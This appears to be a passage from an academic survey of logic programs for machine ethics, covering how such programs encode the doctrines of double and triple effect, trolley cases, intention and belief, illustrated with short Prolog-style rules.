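An event that involves people is bad with respect to a right R if it violates R, and good if it does not. With respect to a value, an event is good if it displays the value, bad if it displays the opposite, and neutral if it does neither.

The program then multiplies three numbers for each good or bad aspect of an event: how many people are involved, how much those people count, and how much the right or value counts. The weight of the event is the sum of the products for its good aspects minus the sum for its bad ones, and the weight of an action is the total weight of its consequences. The number of people comes from the description of the case, and the programmer chooses the other two numbers. Berreby and colleagues mention that one might give children a greater weight than adults, or the right to life a greater weight than the right to property, but they set all the weights to 1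 in their own example.

In that example, a doctor must choose one of three experimental treatments for a group of 100 patients. The last two columns of the table show the totals under each theory of the Good, first with helpfulness as the only value and then with life as the only right.

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Total by value | Total by right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
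| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

When Berreby and colleagues ran the program with the value of helpfulness, the act-utilitarian rule permitted only Gamma. When they ran it with the right to life, the same rule permitted only Alpha, although the patients and their outcomes were identical. The results differ because of the patients whom the treatment leaves unchanged. These patients add no points under helpfulness, but each adds a point under the right to life because the treatment did not kill them.

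Probably nobody who believes in a right to life believes that. By the same rule, a sugar pill that did nothing for any of the 100 patients would score 100 and beat all three treatments. This happens because the program uses default negation, counting an event as good whenever it cannot derive a violation. A programmer could repair the rule by making the absence of a violation neutral. Alpha would then score −20, Beta −25 and Gamma −30. Alpha would still win, but because it kills the fewest people, which is a reason that a defender of rights could recognize.

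A programmer must also choose whether to add the numbers up at all. The principle of least bad consequence, another of the eight versions of the Right, compares actions only by their worst consequence. It permits only Alpha under either theory of the Good, because 20 deaths are fewer than 25 or 30. Beckers and colleagues doubt that one should always sum individual harms weighted by their probabilities, even when everyone agrees on the size of each harm. Programs can also rank duties without numbers, an approach covered under conflicts of duty. The next section covers whether a program should treat a death differently when it is the means to a cure. This happens in Gamma, where 30 of the cured patients receive organs from the 30 who die.

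Richens and colleagues use a different kind of weight, a number λ that they call harm aversion. They multiply the harm by λ and subtract the result from the utility of the outcome. Their two treatments are equally good when λ is 0, but treatment 1 is better at any higher value if the default is no treatment. The formula does not determine λ, so somebody has to decide how much extra benefit would justify a given harm.

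A program can show how much depends on such a decision. In the doctor's case, the programmer can make a death count for more than a cure by raising the weight of the people in the killing event. Under the value of helpfulness, if a death counts w times as much as a cure, Alpha's total is 15 − 20w, Beta's is 30 − 25w and Gamma's is 50 − 30w. Gamma has the highest total when w is below 3.5, Alpha has the highest when w is above 3.5, and Beta never does. If a death counts even twice as much as a cure, all three totals are negative, so a rule that requires benefits to outweigh harms would forbid the doctor to use any of the treatments.

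## Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Many people would object to treatment Gamma even if it had the best total, because the doctor cures some patients with the organs of others who die. The doctrine of double effect turns that objection into a rule. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if what he intends is to save his own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a version by Joseph Mangan from 1949, which permits an act with a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

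- The act is good or indifferent in itself.
- The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

The usual illustration of the doctrine of double effect is a pair of bombers. A terror bomber attacks a town because the deaths of its civilians will frighten the enemy into ending the war. A tactical bomber attacks a munitions factory because destroying it will also end the war, and knows that the raid will kill the same number of civilians nearby. According to the doctrine, the tactical raid may be permissible, but the terror raid is not.

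In their 2007 trolley programs, Pereira and Saptawijaya entered by hand whether a killing was intentional. Their later programs infer whether the killing was a means to an end.

### The counterfactual test

Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, use a single test to distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect. Suppose somebody acts to achieve a goal G, and the act also brings about a harm E. If the counterfactual "if E had not occurred, G would not have occurred" is valid, the harm is a means to the goal and the act is impermissible. Otherwise the harm is a side effect, and the act passes the test.

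They check the counterfactual in three steps, adapted from Judea Pearl's theory of causation with the probabilities left out:

1. *Abduction*: find assumptions that explain what actually happened, including E and G, and add them to the program as facts.
2. *Intervention*: make E false, whatever its usual causes.
3. *Prediction*: compute the consequences and see whether G is now false.

Here is their program for terror bombing, with longer names:

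```
war_ends      ← terror.
terror        ← civilians_die.
civilians_die ← town_hit.
town_hit      ← terror_bombing.
```

The only abducible is "terror_bombing". In the abduction step, the engine must explain why the civilians died and the war ended. The war ends only if there is terror, terror requires deaths, deaths require a hit on the town, and a hit requires the raid. The only explanation is therefore "terror_bombing", which the engine adds as a fact.

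The intervention step changes the rule about deaths:

```
civilians_die ← make(civilians_die).
civilians_die ← town_hit, not make_not(civilians_die).
make_not(civilians_die).
```

The first line can force a condition to be true, but it has no effect here. The last line is the intervention, and it blocks the rule above it. Rückschloß and Weitkämper would delete that rule, but Pereira and Saptawijaya keep it so that they can undo the intervention later.

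In the prediction step, the raid still takes place and hits the town, but nobody dies. Nothing else in the program produces terror, so there is no terror and the war does not end. The counterfactual is therefore valid, which makes the deaths a means and the raid impermissible.

The program for tactical bombing has three rules:

```
war_ends      ← factory_hit.
factory_hit   ← tactical_bombing.
civilians_die ← tactical_bombing.
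```

The explanation this time is "tactical_bombing". The intervention blocks the bottom rule, so no civilians die, but the factory is still destroyed and the war still ends. The counterfactual that the war would not have ended without the civilian deaths is therefore false, so the deaths are a side effect and the raid is judged permissible.

Neither program has a line that marks the killing as intended so, unlike in 2007, there are no labels to exchange. The programmer supplies the goal, the causal rules and the judgement that killing civilians is wrong, and the program derives the rest.

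Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* describes QUALM, a prototype that carries out these steps in a version of Prolog. QUALM gives every change a time stamp. The story starts at time 1 and the present is time 2, so QUALM inserts the intervention at 1.01, just after the facts it alters, and can cancel it at 1.02. QUALM uses the well-founded semantics instead of answer sets. Under this semantics, each program has exactly one model, in which a statement can be true, false or undefined. Both approaches give the same results for the short programs in this section.

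Jonathan Bennett had arrived at much the same test in his 1980 Tanner Lectures. He asked whether each bomber would have been less likely to go ahead if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on which other beliefs change too. If no others do, the terror bomber still expects terror, and neither man cancels. If each man also revises everything he could infer, the tactical bomber infers that his bombs will miss the factory, and both cancel. The answers differ only if the men revise their beliefs about the effects of the deaths but not their beliefs about the causes. The intervention step does this because it cuts the deaths off from their causes.

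Bennett saw no reason to attach moral weight to that difference. Both bombers knowingly kill the same people, and both would be glad to reach their goals without killing them. The program doesn't supply a reason why the difference should matter morally.

The test also covers only part of the doctrine. It would permit a tactical raid that destroyed one small factory and killed a million people, because the deaths would still be a side effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common misreading of the doctrine is that a harm is permissible merely because nobody intended it. A programmer would have to add a comparison of harms and benefits, which requires choosing weights and baselines.

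### Loop and the doctrine of triple effect

Judith Jarvis Thomson devised the Loop case in 1985 as an objection to the doctrine. Hank can turn the trolley onto a side track that loops back towards the five. A heavy man is sitting on the loop, and his body would stop the trolley. If he were not there, the trolley would go round and kill the five from the other side.

```
saved           ← man_hit.
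man_hit         ← trolley_on_loop, man_on_loop.
trolley_on_loop ← divert.
man_on_loop.
```

If we make "man_hit" false, the five are no longer saved, so the collision is a means of saving them. The doctrine of double effect therefore forbids Hank to divert the trolley. Thomson thought he may divert it, since an extra piece of track could hardly make a moral difference, and she concluded that we should give up the doctrine.

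Other people are less sure. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), 56% of the surveyed visitors to a website judged it permissible to divert the trolley in Loop. The figure was 72% in a similar case where a heavy object on the loop stops the trolley and the man happens to be standing in front of it, so his death is a side effect.

That difference is in the direction the doctrine predicts, but it is small. In the same study, 89% permitted turning the trolley onto an ordinary side track and 11% permitted the shove from the footbridge. As Hauser and colleagues point out, the shove also involves physical contact and creates a new threat, so the distinction between means and side effects probably accounts for only part of the 78-point gap. A program that gets Footbridge right by testing for means may therefore do so for a reason that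 isn't most people's main one. Asking people for their reasons doesn't help much. Of the 23 people who judged Loop and its twin differently and gave usable explanations, three named a difference that could account for their judgements.

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports 70,000 responses to the ordinary side track, Loop and Footbridge cases. The order of acceptability was the same in every country, with Loop in the middle, but levels of acceptance varied considerably between countries. A program that can only classify actions as permitted or forbidden cannot represent Loop's middle position.

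Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to explain why diverting the trolley in Loop is permissible. The doctrine forbids acting *in order that* a harm occur and is less strict about acting *because* it will occur. *The Loop Case and Kamm’s Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao 2008) describes her main example, in which a host wants to give a party for fun. The party will leave a mess, and she would not give it if she had to clean up alone, but she expects her guests to feel indebted and help. She gives the party because they will feel indebted, not in order that they feel indebted. Kamm thinks that Hank likewise diverts the trolley because it will hit the man, not in order that it hit him.

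Pereira and Saptawijaya encode this with another counterfactual: if nobody had pushed the man, the trolley would not have hit him. In Loop, the abduction step has to explain a push, and it cannot, because the program contains no such action. The counterfactual is therefore not valid. They conclude that nobody had to do anything to put the man in harm's way, and that diverting is permissible. In a variant called Loop-Push, the loop is empty and Hank must also push a man onto it. The fact "man_on_loop" gives way to a rule, and "push" becomes an abducible:

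```
man_on_loop ← push.
```

The explanation is now that Hank diverted the trolley and pushed the man. Without the push, nobody would be on the loop for the trolley to hit, so the counterfactual is valid and the program forbids the plan under both doctrines.

These are the verdicts that Kamm wants, but the program reaches them by asking whether anyone placed the victim there, which is a different matter from acting in order that he be harmed. To see the difference, we can mention the residents in the terror-bombing program:

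```
civilians_die ← town_hit, civilians_in_town.
civilians_in_town.
```

Nobody moved the civilians into the town, so the raid passes the placing test and the program permits it. But terror bombing is a standard example of acting in order to bring about a harm. The program has the same structure as Loop, apart from the names and one extra link.

Kamm's own analysis suggests a better encoding. In her view, diverting the trolley solves Hank's original problem, a trolley coming at the five from the front, and creates a new one, a trolley coming from behind. The man's body then removes the new problem.

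```
saved         ← safe_in_front, not threat_behind.
safe_in_front ← divert.
threat_behind ← divert, not man_hit.
```

With these lines in place of "saved ← man_hit", a general rule could excuse a harm whose only contribution is to remove a danger that the act itself created. Terror bombing would not be excused, because the civilians' deaths remove no danger that the raid created. Loop-Push would still require the placing test.

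The repair depends on treating the front and the back as separate threats, which Liao finds implausible. Hank has the same reason to keep the trolley from hitting the five from either direction, so his aim is simply to keep it from hitting them. If the programmer writes one condition for both threats, diverting the trolley does not remove that condition, and hitting the man is a means again. Liao also doubts that the distinction matters morally. Someone might invite a rich friend to an expensive restaurant to enjoy his company, but only because he expects the friend to insist on paying. A free dinner is not his aim, but he still seems to be taking advantage of his friend.

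### Following the chain instead

Berreby and colleagues use their causal chains to decide whether a harm is a means, without imagining it away. Their 2015 program treats using an event as a means as equivalent to intending it, so one test does the work of two of Mangan's conditions. (A version in modal logic, *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), belongs with the discussion of intention in the next section.) One of the rules, in the notation used earlier, is:

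```
impermissible(A, T) ← occurs(A, T), cons(A, E1), cons(E1, E2),
                      undesirable(E1), desirable(E2).
```

Under the rule that forbids the shove in Footbridge, an action is impermissible if it leads to a bad event that in turn leads to a good one. If the side track loops back to the five, the rule also forbids Hank to divert the trolley, because the trolley's collision with the man prevents its collision with the five. The doctrine of triple effect is left to later work.

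The rule above forbids terror bombing if the programmer divides the raid into separate events for the civilian deaths, the population's panic and the enemy's surrender, and counts peace as a right. But if the programmer writes tactical bombing as a single event, an explosion that destroys the factory and kills the civilians, the rule forbids that too, because the explosion is undesirable (it ends lives) and leads to the surrender. To get the expected verdict, the programmer has to write the destruction of the factory and the deaths as separate events. Pereira and Saptawijaya's test avoids this difficulty because it removes one condition at a time and leaves the explosion's other effects in place.

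Two more rules are meant for agents who reach a good result by preventing a good event, but as written they can never apply. The program counts an event as prevented only if it never happens, but an event can cause or prevent something in the program only if it does happen. So neither rule covers a general who turns back a delivery of medicine to make a city surrender. The counterfactual test does, because the city would not have surrendered if the medicine had arrived.

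Berreby and colleagues do encode proportionality. Their program forbids an act if it causes a bad event that involves more people than a good event it also causes, so Hank may not throw the switch when five people are on the side track and one is on the main track. But the rule compares events only in pairs, so it would not forbid an act that caused one rescue of five people and three separate accidents that killed two people each.

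### When the war would have ended anyway

Suppose the enemy was about to run out of fuel and would have surrendered the same week without any terror. We add two lines to the terror-bombing program:

```
war_ends ← fuel_gone, not terror.
fuel_gone.
```

The abduction step finds the same explanation as before. When the intervention makes the deaths false, the terror disappears, but the new rule applies and the war ends anyway. The counterfactual fails, so the program classifies the deaths as a side effect and permits the raid. Yet the bomber killed civilians to spread terror, and the terror ended the war, just as before.

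This is another case of preemption, which the causal chains of Berreby and colleagues handle. In such a chain, the raid leads to the deaths, the deaths to the panic, and the panic to the surrender, while the fuel shortage leads to nothing.

Pereira and Saptawijaya face a similar problem when two allied countries bomb together and either country's victims would be enough to terrify the enemy. If we remove only one country's victims, the other's remain and the war still ends, so each country's killing counts as a side effect when considered separately. To get the expected verdict that the killing is a means, they ask what would have happened if neither country had killed anyone. This treats the raid as a joint action by a single agent, which is reasonable for allies but not for two air forces that happen to attack on the same night.

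There are several ways to repair the test:

- *Leave out what the bomber did not know.* Pereira and Saptawijaya evaluate the counterfactual from the perspective of the person who acts. If he knew nothing about the fuel, it should not be in the program, and the raid is impermissible again. But a bomber who knows about the fuel and bombs the town to make sure would still pass.
- *State the goal more precisely.* If the goal is that the war end by Friday and the fuel would have lasted until Sunday, the counterfactual is valid. This works only when the other cause is slower.
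- *Switch off the other cause as well.* A second intervention can make "fuel_gone" false. Somebody then has to decide which causes to switch off, and it is tempting to decide by looking at the verdict.
- *Follow the route the bomber relied on.* *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010) defends a strict definition, on which a person intends an effect if it is his end or he believes that it belongs to the causal sequence that will bring about his end. A bomber who relies on terror then intends the deaths, whatever the state of the enemy's fuel. The program now needs his beliefs as well as the causal facts.

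The raid was also disproportionate, since it gained almost nothing. But a tactical raid in the same week would have been disproportionate for the same reason, so proportionality doesn't explain what is wrong with terror bombing in particular.

### When the civilians need only seem dead

The terror-bombing program has the line "terror ← civilians_die". In his Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Bennett argued that the bomber's plan requires only that the civilians' bodies stop working for long enough that everybody believes they are dead. If they all got up again after the surrender, the raid would have served its purpose just as well. The bomber knows that this won't happen, but his plan doesn't require their condition to be permanent.

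```
war_ends       ← terror.
terror         ← seem_dead.
seem_dead      ← bodies_wrecked.
civilians_die  ← bodies_wrecked.
bodies_wrecked ← terror_bombing.
```

If we make the deaths false, the bodies are still wrecked, the people still seem dead and the war still ends, so the program classifies the deaths as a side effect. The same test can be applied to the trolley cases. Pereira and Saptawijaya's Loop program treats being hit as the harm. If we add "man_dies ← man_hit" and test the death instead, the five would still have been saved without it. Ian would likewise be permitted to shove the man in Footbridge.

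Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the harm is so close to the means that separating them seems like a trick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear solution has emerged.

Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for “Closeness*, replies that something has to produce the convincing scene. The bomber does not use holograms or drugs. He produces the appearance of death by killing people. In the program, this changes one line:

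```
seem_dead ← civilians_die.
```

The deaths are now a means and the raid is impermissible. Both programs fit all the events in the story, and they differ only in whether the appearance comes from the death or from the damage that causes it. Bennett's version may be more precise, since a body doesn't look any different because it will never recover. But a programmer who wrote Delaney's line would not be making an obvious mistake, and the verdict depends on which version is used.

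Delaney accepts that his reply doesn't work for a case by Mark Johnston. The enemy is in an impregnable fortress and watches screens that show only whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets. When the screens show explosions, the enemy surrenders.

```
war_ends      ← screens_show.
screens_show  ← detonation.
civilians_die ← detonation.
```

The deaths do not contribute to what appears on the screens. Apart from the names, this program is identical to the tactical-bombing program. Any test based only on how the rules connect must therefore return the same verdict for both raids. Distinguishing them requires more information in the program.

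One candidate is a list of effects that are too close to separate:

```
means(E) ← means(F), close(F, E).
```

Delaney suggests something like this. On one version of his proposal, a rational person who intends to detonate nuclear weapons over civilians must also intend to kill them. He admits that closeness is a vague notion and that, as far as he knows, nobody has replaced it with a precise standard. The programmer would have to list the pairs of effects that count as close and decide where to stop. If two effects were close whenever one could not in practice happen without the other, the tactical bomber would also intend the deaths he causes. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) discusses logics of intention that make this opposite mistake of treating side effects as intended, which it calls the problem of side-effects.

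Under another possible rule, anyone who does something to make it appear that people are dead, foreseeing that it will really kill them, counts as intending their deaths. This rule needs no list of pairs, and it forbids the raid on the screens. Delaney rejects it because it changes the meaning of "intending" to save the doctrine. He warns against "backsolving", which is deciding whether an act is permissible and then sorting its effects into intended and foreseen to fit that verdict. A programmer who adjusts rules until they give the right verdicts in the trolley cases risks doing the same.

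The danger is greater because people's descriptions of a case may already reflect their moral judgment of it. Joshua Knobe's research, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people are more likely to say that someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. If a man diverts a trolley onto a worker to save a rare wildflower, some might say that he intended the death, though the causal structure is the same as in Bystander.

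Warren Quinn's repair seems better than either of these. He asks whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that serves the agent's purpose precisely because they are involved, and whether it harms them. Their deaths need not serve that purpose. In a program, this means applying the counterfactual test to what the agent does to people instead of to their deaths. If the bombs had not wrecked the civilians' bodies, the war would not have ended, so the test now classifies Bennett's version of terror bombing as harm as a means. Beyond the three steps, the programmer only has to mark which conditions involve people.

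Quinn's proposal has costs of its own:

- It doesn't clearly cover Johnston's case. If the screens show only where a bomb went off, an evacuated town would have served just as well, and the civilians' involvement was no use to anyone.
- It covers too much elsewhere. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades uses his own body, so his act falls in the worse category, although defenders of double effect usually excuse his death as a side effect. The program would need another reason to permit it.
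- It is not a strict prohibition. Quinn held that harming people in this way needs a greater benefit to justify it, so the programmer has to replace a constraint with a number for how much greater.

### When two people have different reasons

Suppose either of two people can divert the trolley in Loop. Vera wants to save the five. After she throws the switch, she means to run and pull the man off the track if she can. Walter recognizes the man as an enemy and throws the switch so that the trolley will kill him. The program needs a variable for the person:

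```
saved           ← man_hit.
man_hit         ← trolley_on_loop, man_on_loop.
trolley_on_loop ← divert(Person).
man_on_loop.
```

Under double effect, the program forbids both of them to divert the trolley. Under triple effect, it permits both, because neither placed the man on the loop. Kamm's doctrine is meant to distinguish people who act because a harm will occur from people who act in order that it occur. Walter clearly acts in order that the harm occur, yet the program permits his action.

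Bennett might not consider this a flaw in the program. He thought rules for deciding what to do should not mention the decider's intentions, which matter when we judge people afterwards. On that view, Vera and Walter do the same thing, so the same verdict is correct for both, but Walter deserves more blame. A defender of double or triple effect cannot say this so easily, because both doctrines make whether an act is permissible depend on intention.

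The easiest repair is to state the aim:

```
impermissible(P) ← divert(P), aims_at(P, man_hit).
aims_at(walter, man_hit).
```

An aim is a psychological fact, so perhaps the programmer may supply it, just as the programmer supplies Carl's injury. But the program was meant to work out the distinction between "because" and "in order that", and here the programmer has already worked it out.

Kamm offers material for deriving it. She borrows from Michael Bratman the idea that people who intend an effect look for ways to bring it about, try another way if one fails, and avoid plans that conflict with it. If the trolley were about to jump over the man, Walter would give it an extra push to make sure of hitting him, and Vera would not. A rule could use two of these signs:

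```
intends(P, E) ← would_retry(P, E), not tries_to_stop(P, E).
```

This separates Vera from Walter, but it requires facts about what they would do in situations that never arise. It also misses some intentions to kill. Liao imagines a guest at a party whose mortal enemy asks him to pass the nuts. The guest knows that his enemy has a deadly allergy to them, and he passes the tray. If the enemy decided not to eat any, the guest would not try to kill him by other means. The guest obviously intends to kill him, but "would_retry" is false, so the program derives no intention. If Walter also intended to kill but would not try again, the program would permit him to divert the trolley.

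## Intention, knowledge and belief

The program needed a line stating what Walter aimed at to distinguish his case from Vera's. Aims are harder to write down than causes because they depend on how a person thinks of what he aims at. In the Greek story, Oedipus marries Jocasta without knowing that she is his mother. He intends to marry Jocasta but not to marry his mother, although he does both in the same wedding.

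Logicians call a statement *extensional* if it stays true whenever we replace one name for a thing with another name for the same thing. "Oedipus marries Jocasta" is extensional, and so are the causal statements of the last two sections. If the trolley hits the man on the loop, and that man is the town's baker, it hits the town's baker. "Oedipus intends to marry Jocasta" is *intensional*, because the replacement can make it false. (The word has an "s" in the middle. Statements about belief, knowledge and desire are intensional too, whether or not anybody intends anything.)

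Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord argued in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* that this makes logic programs too weak for the doctrine. In their example, someone knows that the owner of a knife is the killer but doesn't know that Moe, who owns the knife, is the killer. All of this could easily be true at once. But if "knows" is an ordinary predicate of first-order logic, we can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the person does know that Moe is the killer, which is a contradiction.

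They direct this objection at the programs of Berreby and colleagues and of Pereira and Saptawijaya, which are all extensional. They add that double effect requires general statements about agents, effects and amounts of utility, and that some of these statements must appear inside beliefs and intentions. They say programs built from a few simple conditions cannot express such statements.

### Double effect in a modal logic

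Their alternative is a modal logic, which adds operators that apply to whole statements. I(a, t, φ) means that agent a intends at time t that φ be true, and similar operators stand for belief, knowledge and desire. An obligation operator relates a situation to what the agent ought to do in it. φ can itself contain operators, so the logic can express "Ana believes that Ben intends to leave". It uses the event calculus to represent time and events.

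An action complies with double effect if it meets four conditions:

- F1: The background information does not prove that the action is forbidden.
- F2: The good effects outweigh the bad ones by more than a chosen amount.
- F3: The information proves that the agent intends at least one good effect, and does not prove that the agent intends any bad one.
- F4: No bad effect is a means to a good one.

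F1 and the second half of F3 work like default negation. An agent is treated as having no bad intention unless someone has supplied premises from which one follows.

To check F4, the theorem prover deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm, and tests whether the benefit disappears. This handles Bennett's civilians, who need only seem dead, because it removes the civilians themselves and not just their deaths. But it goes wrong when one person receives both the harm and the benefit. For example, a filling hurts a patient and saves her tooth. Deleting the patient also deletes the saved tooth, so the pain counts as a means and the dentist may not do the filling. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the definition becomes unintuitive when two effects share an object, and offer it as a first attempt.

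Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated two trolley cases, with two people on the main track instead of five. The prover classed switching the trolley onto a track with one person on it as permissible, and pushing one person in front of it as forbidden. The programmer wrote in the agent's duty to save the two people, and a general rule turned any duty that an agent has and recognizes into an intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have preferred the program to derive the duty from simpler premises, but they point out that experimenters also tell their human subjects to save the people.

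The switch and push cases differed only in F4, the causal test. The agent had the same good intention in both and no provable bad one, so the intention operator did not distinguish them. Without F4, the prover would classify the push as permissible, because there is no premise that the agent intends the death. Logic programs can run causal tests too.

F3 makes a difference only if someone supplies a bad intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only that car's action violates F3. F3 would also distinguish Vera from Walter at an ordinary switch, provided that someone had already written down that Walter intends to kill.

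### The clause they left out

The informal version of their doctrine has a fifth condition. If the action has bad effects, the agent must wish that the situation were different and the action unnecessary. The 2017 program omits this condition because it involves a counterfactual inside a mental state. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2018) splits it into a desire and a belief. The agent must desire to be in a situation that offers a permitted action with no bad effects, and must believe that in such a situation it would not do what it is about to do.

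Their rule for counterfactuals is roughly that "If P had been true, Q would have been true" is provable if some subset of the premises is consistent with P and, together with P, proves Q. Inside a belief, the subset comes from what the agent believes. With this rule, the prover derived both parts of the missing condition for the trolley cases, the desire in under a second and the belief in about eight seconds.

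However, the rule is too permissive, because it lets us prove opposite counterfactuals. Suppose the premises include "the man died" and "the man died only if the trolley turned". Each is consistent with the trolley's not turning, so we can prove that he would still have died in that case by selecting the first premise, and that he would not have died by selecting the second. An intervention in a logic program avoids this because it works out again, from the causes, whether he died.

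The prover derives the regret from an assumption that agents do only what is permitted, and choose actions with purely good effects when they can. This describes decent agents in general, so the car that likes killing dogs would also pass the fifth condition unless someone wrote it in as an exception.

### Propositions as terms

The contradiction about Moe depends on a rule that equals may replace equals, and ordinary logic programs have no such rule. In Prolog and ASP, an expression like "marry(jocasta)" can serve as a term, which is a name that stands for itself. Two terms are equal only if they are written the same way. The story of Oedipus then needs a separate predicate to record that two names belong to one woman:

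```
intends(oedipus, marry(jocasta)).
marries(oedipus, jocasta).
same(jocasta, mother_of(oedipus)).
marries(X, Z) ← marries(X, Y), same(Y, Z).
```

The program derives that Oedipus marries his mother, but not that he intends to, because it has no rule for exchanging names inside "intends". In first-order logic, one can exchange names for the same thing unless something prevents it, but in a logic program one can do so only where the programmer has written a rule for it. The programmer therefore has to decide whether each predicate is extensional, which is tedious, but the contradiction never arises.

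The harder task is to get the conclusions that *should* follow. If Ana believes that Carl is hurt, and believes that hurt people need help, she presumably believes that Carl needs help. A program that stores beliefs as terms does not know this until it has a rule:

```
believes(A, Q) ← believes(A, P), believes(A, if(P, Q)).
```

If Ana believes P and believes Q, she should also believe "P and Q", but a rule that adds every such combination would never stop. From P alone it produces "P and P", then "P and (P and P)", and so on, so the programmer has to list the combinations worth considering. The program needs further rules for Ana's beliefs about Ben's reasoning, and for what she believes he believes about hers. The programmer must also distinguish "Ana does not believe P" from "Ana believes that P is false", which is easy to forget when the language already has two kinds of negation.

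The modal logic does all this with one rule, under which agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that people don't reason this way, and say the rule better suits organizations and other deliberate agents. As written, the rule also carries every belief forward to all later times, so an agent that learns it was wrong holds both the old belief and the new one. The logic is also undecidable, so no prover is guaranteed to finish on every question, whereas a logic program without nested terms always finishes.

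Their own prover uses a trick similar to the one above. Before each step of ordinary reasoning, it replaces every statement that begins with an operator by a simple symbol, so that nothing inside the statement can be exchanged. They call this shadowing. The alternatives were to treat operators as predicates, which is fast but leads to contradictions, or to encode the whole proof system in first-order logic, which they found accurate but extremely slow.

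So the claim that logic programs must become inconsistent is wrong, at least for standard programs. The complaint about expressive power is fairer. The terror-bombing program in the last section contains no beliefs, and a programmer who wanted to model several people reasoning about each other's intentions would be better off with the modal logic.

Even modal logic may not make enough distinctions. In the usual semantics, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so two propositions that are true in the same worlds are the same proposition. Khaitovich and Özgün argue in *Hyperintensional Intention* that this is too coarse for intentions. Suppose that a monarch spends all tax money on ceremonies, and a citizen intends to pay her taxes to stay out of trouble. She knows that her taxes are paid if and only if they pay for ceremonies, so, unlike Oedipus, she isn't missing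 any relevant fact. She still need not intend to pay for ceremonies.

Their solution is that people intend only what answers the question they are trying to decide. The citizen is deciding whether to pay, not what to fund. A logic program could express their main principle as follows:

```
intends(A, Q) ← intends(A, P), entails(P, Q),
                deciding(A, D), answers(Q, D).
```

The result depends mostly on the last condition, which the programmer has to stipulate. Mark Johnston's bomber, who wants explosions to appear on the enemy's screens, might say that he was only deciding how to make them appear. If the programmer accepts that description, the bomber does not count as intending the deaths. The problem of closeness therefore becomes the problem of determining which question the bomber was deciding.

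### What the agent knows

A program can also express belief without a belief operator, by representing only one person's point of view. *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs* (2024) describes this reading of ASP, in which each answer set is a set of beliefs that an agent behind the program might hold.

Saptawijaya and Pereira take this approach in a version of Loop on a foggy day. The agent, whom we can call Hank again, sees only part of the side track and takes it to be straight. Slightly simplified, the program is:

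```
saved    ← straight, diverted.
saved    ← loop, man_hit.
man_hit  ← diverted.
straight ← foggy.
loop     ← not foggy.
foggy.
```

The counterfactual test checks whether the five would have died if the trolley had not hit the man. In the fog, they would still have been saved, because the trolley would have run off along a straight track. The collision is therefore a side effect, and Hank may divert the trolley. When the fog lifts, an update makes "foggy" false, and the program derives that the track loops. The five would now have died without the collision, so double effect forbids diverting the trolley.

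This is a natural use of default negation, and it would be hard to handle with the modal rule that preserves all beliefs. Saptawijaya and Pereira let Hank defend his decision afterwards. It was permissible given what he knew at the time, and even with his present knowledge he can say that the five would have died if he had left the trolley alone.

Read literally, however, the fourth line of the program means that fog makes the track straight, when fog only makes Hank *believe* that it is. The program cannot represent that the track loops while Hank thinks it doesn't, which is what somebody judging him would want to say. The programmer could fix this by stating "loop" as a fact and putting "believes(hank, straight)" in the rule about fog. The test for permissibility would then use Hank's beliefs, and the rules about what happens to the trolley would use the real track.

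In a sequel, the man on the loop is too light to stop the trolley, so Hank pushes a heavy cart onto the track from a bridge. He then learns that a heavy man was inside. According to Saptawijaya and Pereira, the five would not have been saved if the trolley had not hit this man, so Hank must appeal to the doctrine of triple effect to defend himself. But in their program, the cart is also heavy enough to stop the trolley, and would do so even if the trolley did not hit the man. His death is therefore a side effect, and the doctrine of double effect already permits the push.

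The defence by triple effect depends on whether the trolley would still have hit the man if nobody had pushed him. It would have, since Hank pushed the cart, not the man, so Hank is excused. "Push the cart" and "push the man" are separate terms in the program, like Oedipus's two descriptions of his bride. This result is fair to Hank, who didn't know about the man. But he would also be excused if he had known all along and chosen the cart for that reason, because the program would contain the same facts and rules.

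### Guilty beyond reasonable doubt

Jurors must infer what someone intended from what other people saw. *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, by Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira, combines a logic-programming system for decisions with P-log, a language for probabilities. Saptawijaya and Pereira describe the paper's example, a variant of Footbridge in which nobody saw the push. The jurors know only that the man from the bridge died on the track and that the defendant was on the bridge at the time.

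The court may also learn that the defendant was running in a hurry or that the bridge was slippery. Either fact would make an accident more likely. The program computes the probability that he shoved the man intentionally, and the verdict is guilty only if this probability is at least 0.95.

The verdict can change with new evidence. In an invented example, if the defendant was not running, the probability that he shoved the victim intentionally is 0.97 on a dry bridge and 0.6 on a slippery one. A witness says that he was walking. Nobody knows whether the bridge was slippery that day, but at that time of year it is slippery one day in ten. The probability of an intentional shove is therefore 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.933, so he is not guilty. When a second witness testifies that the bridge was dry, the probability rises to 0.97 and he is guilty.

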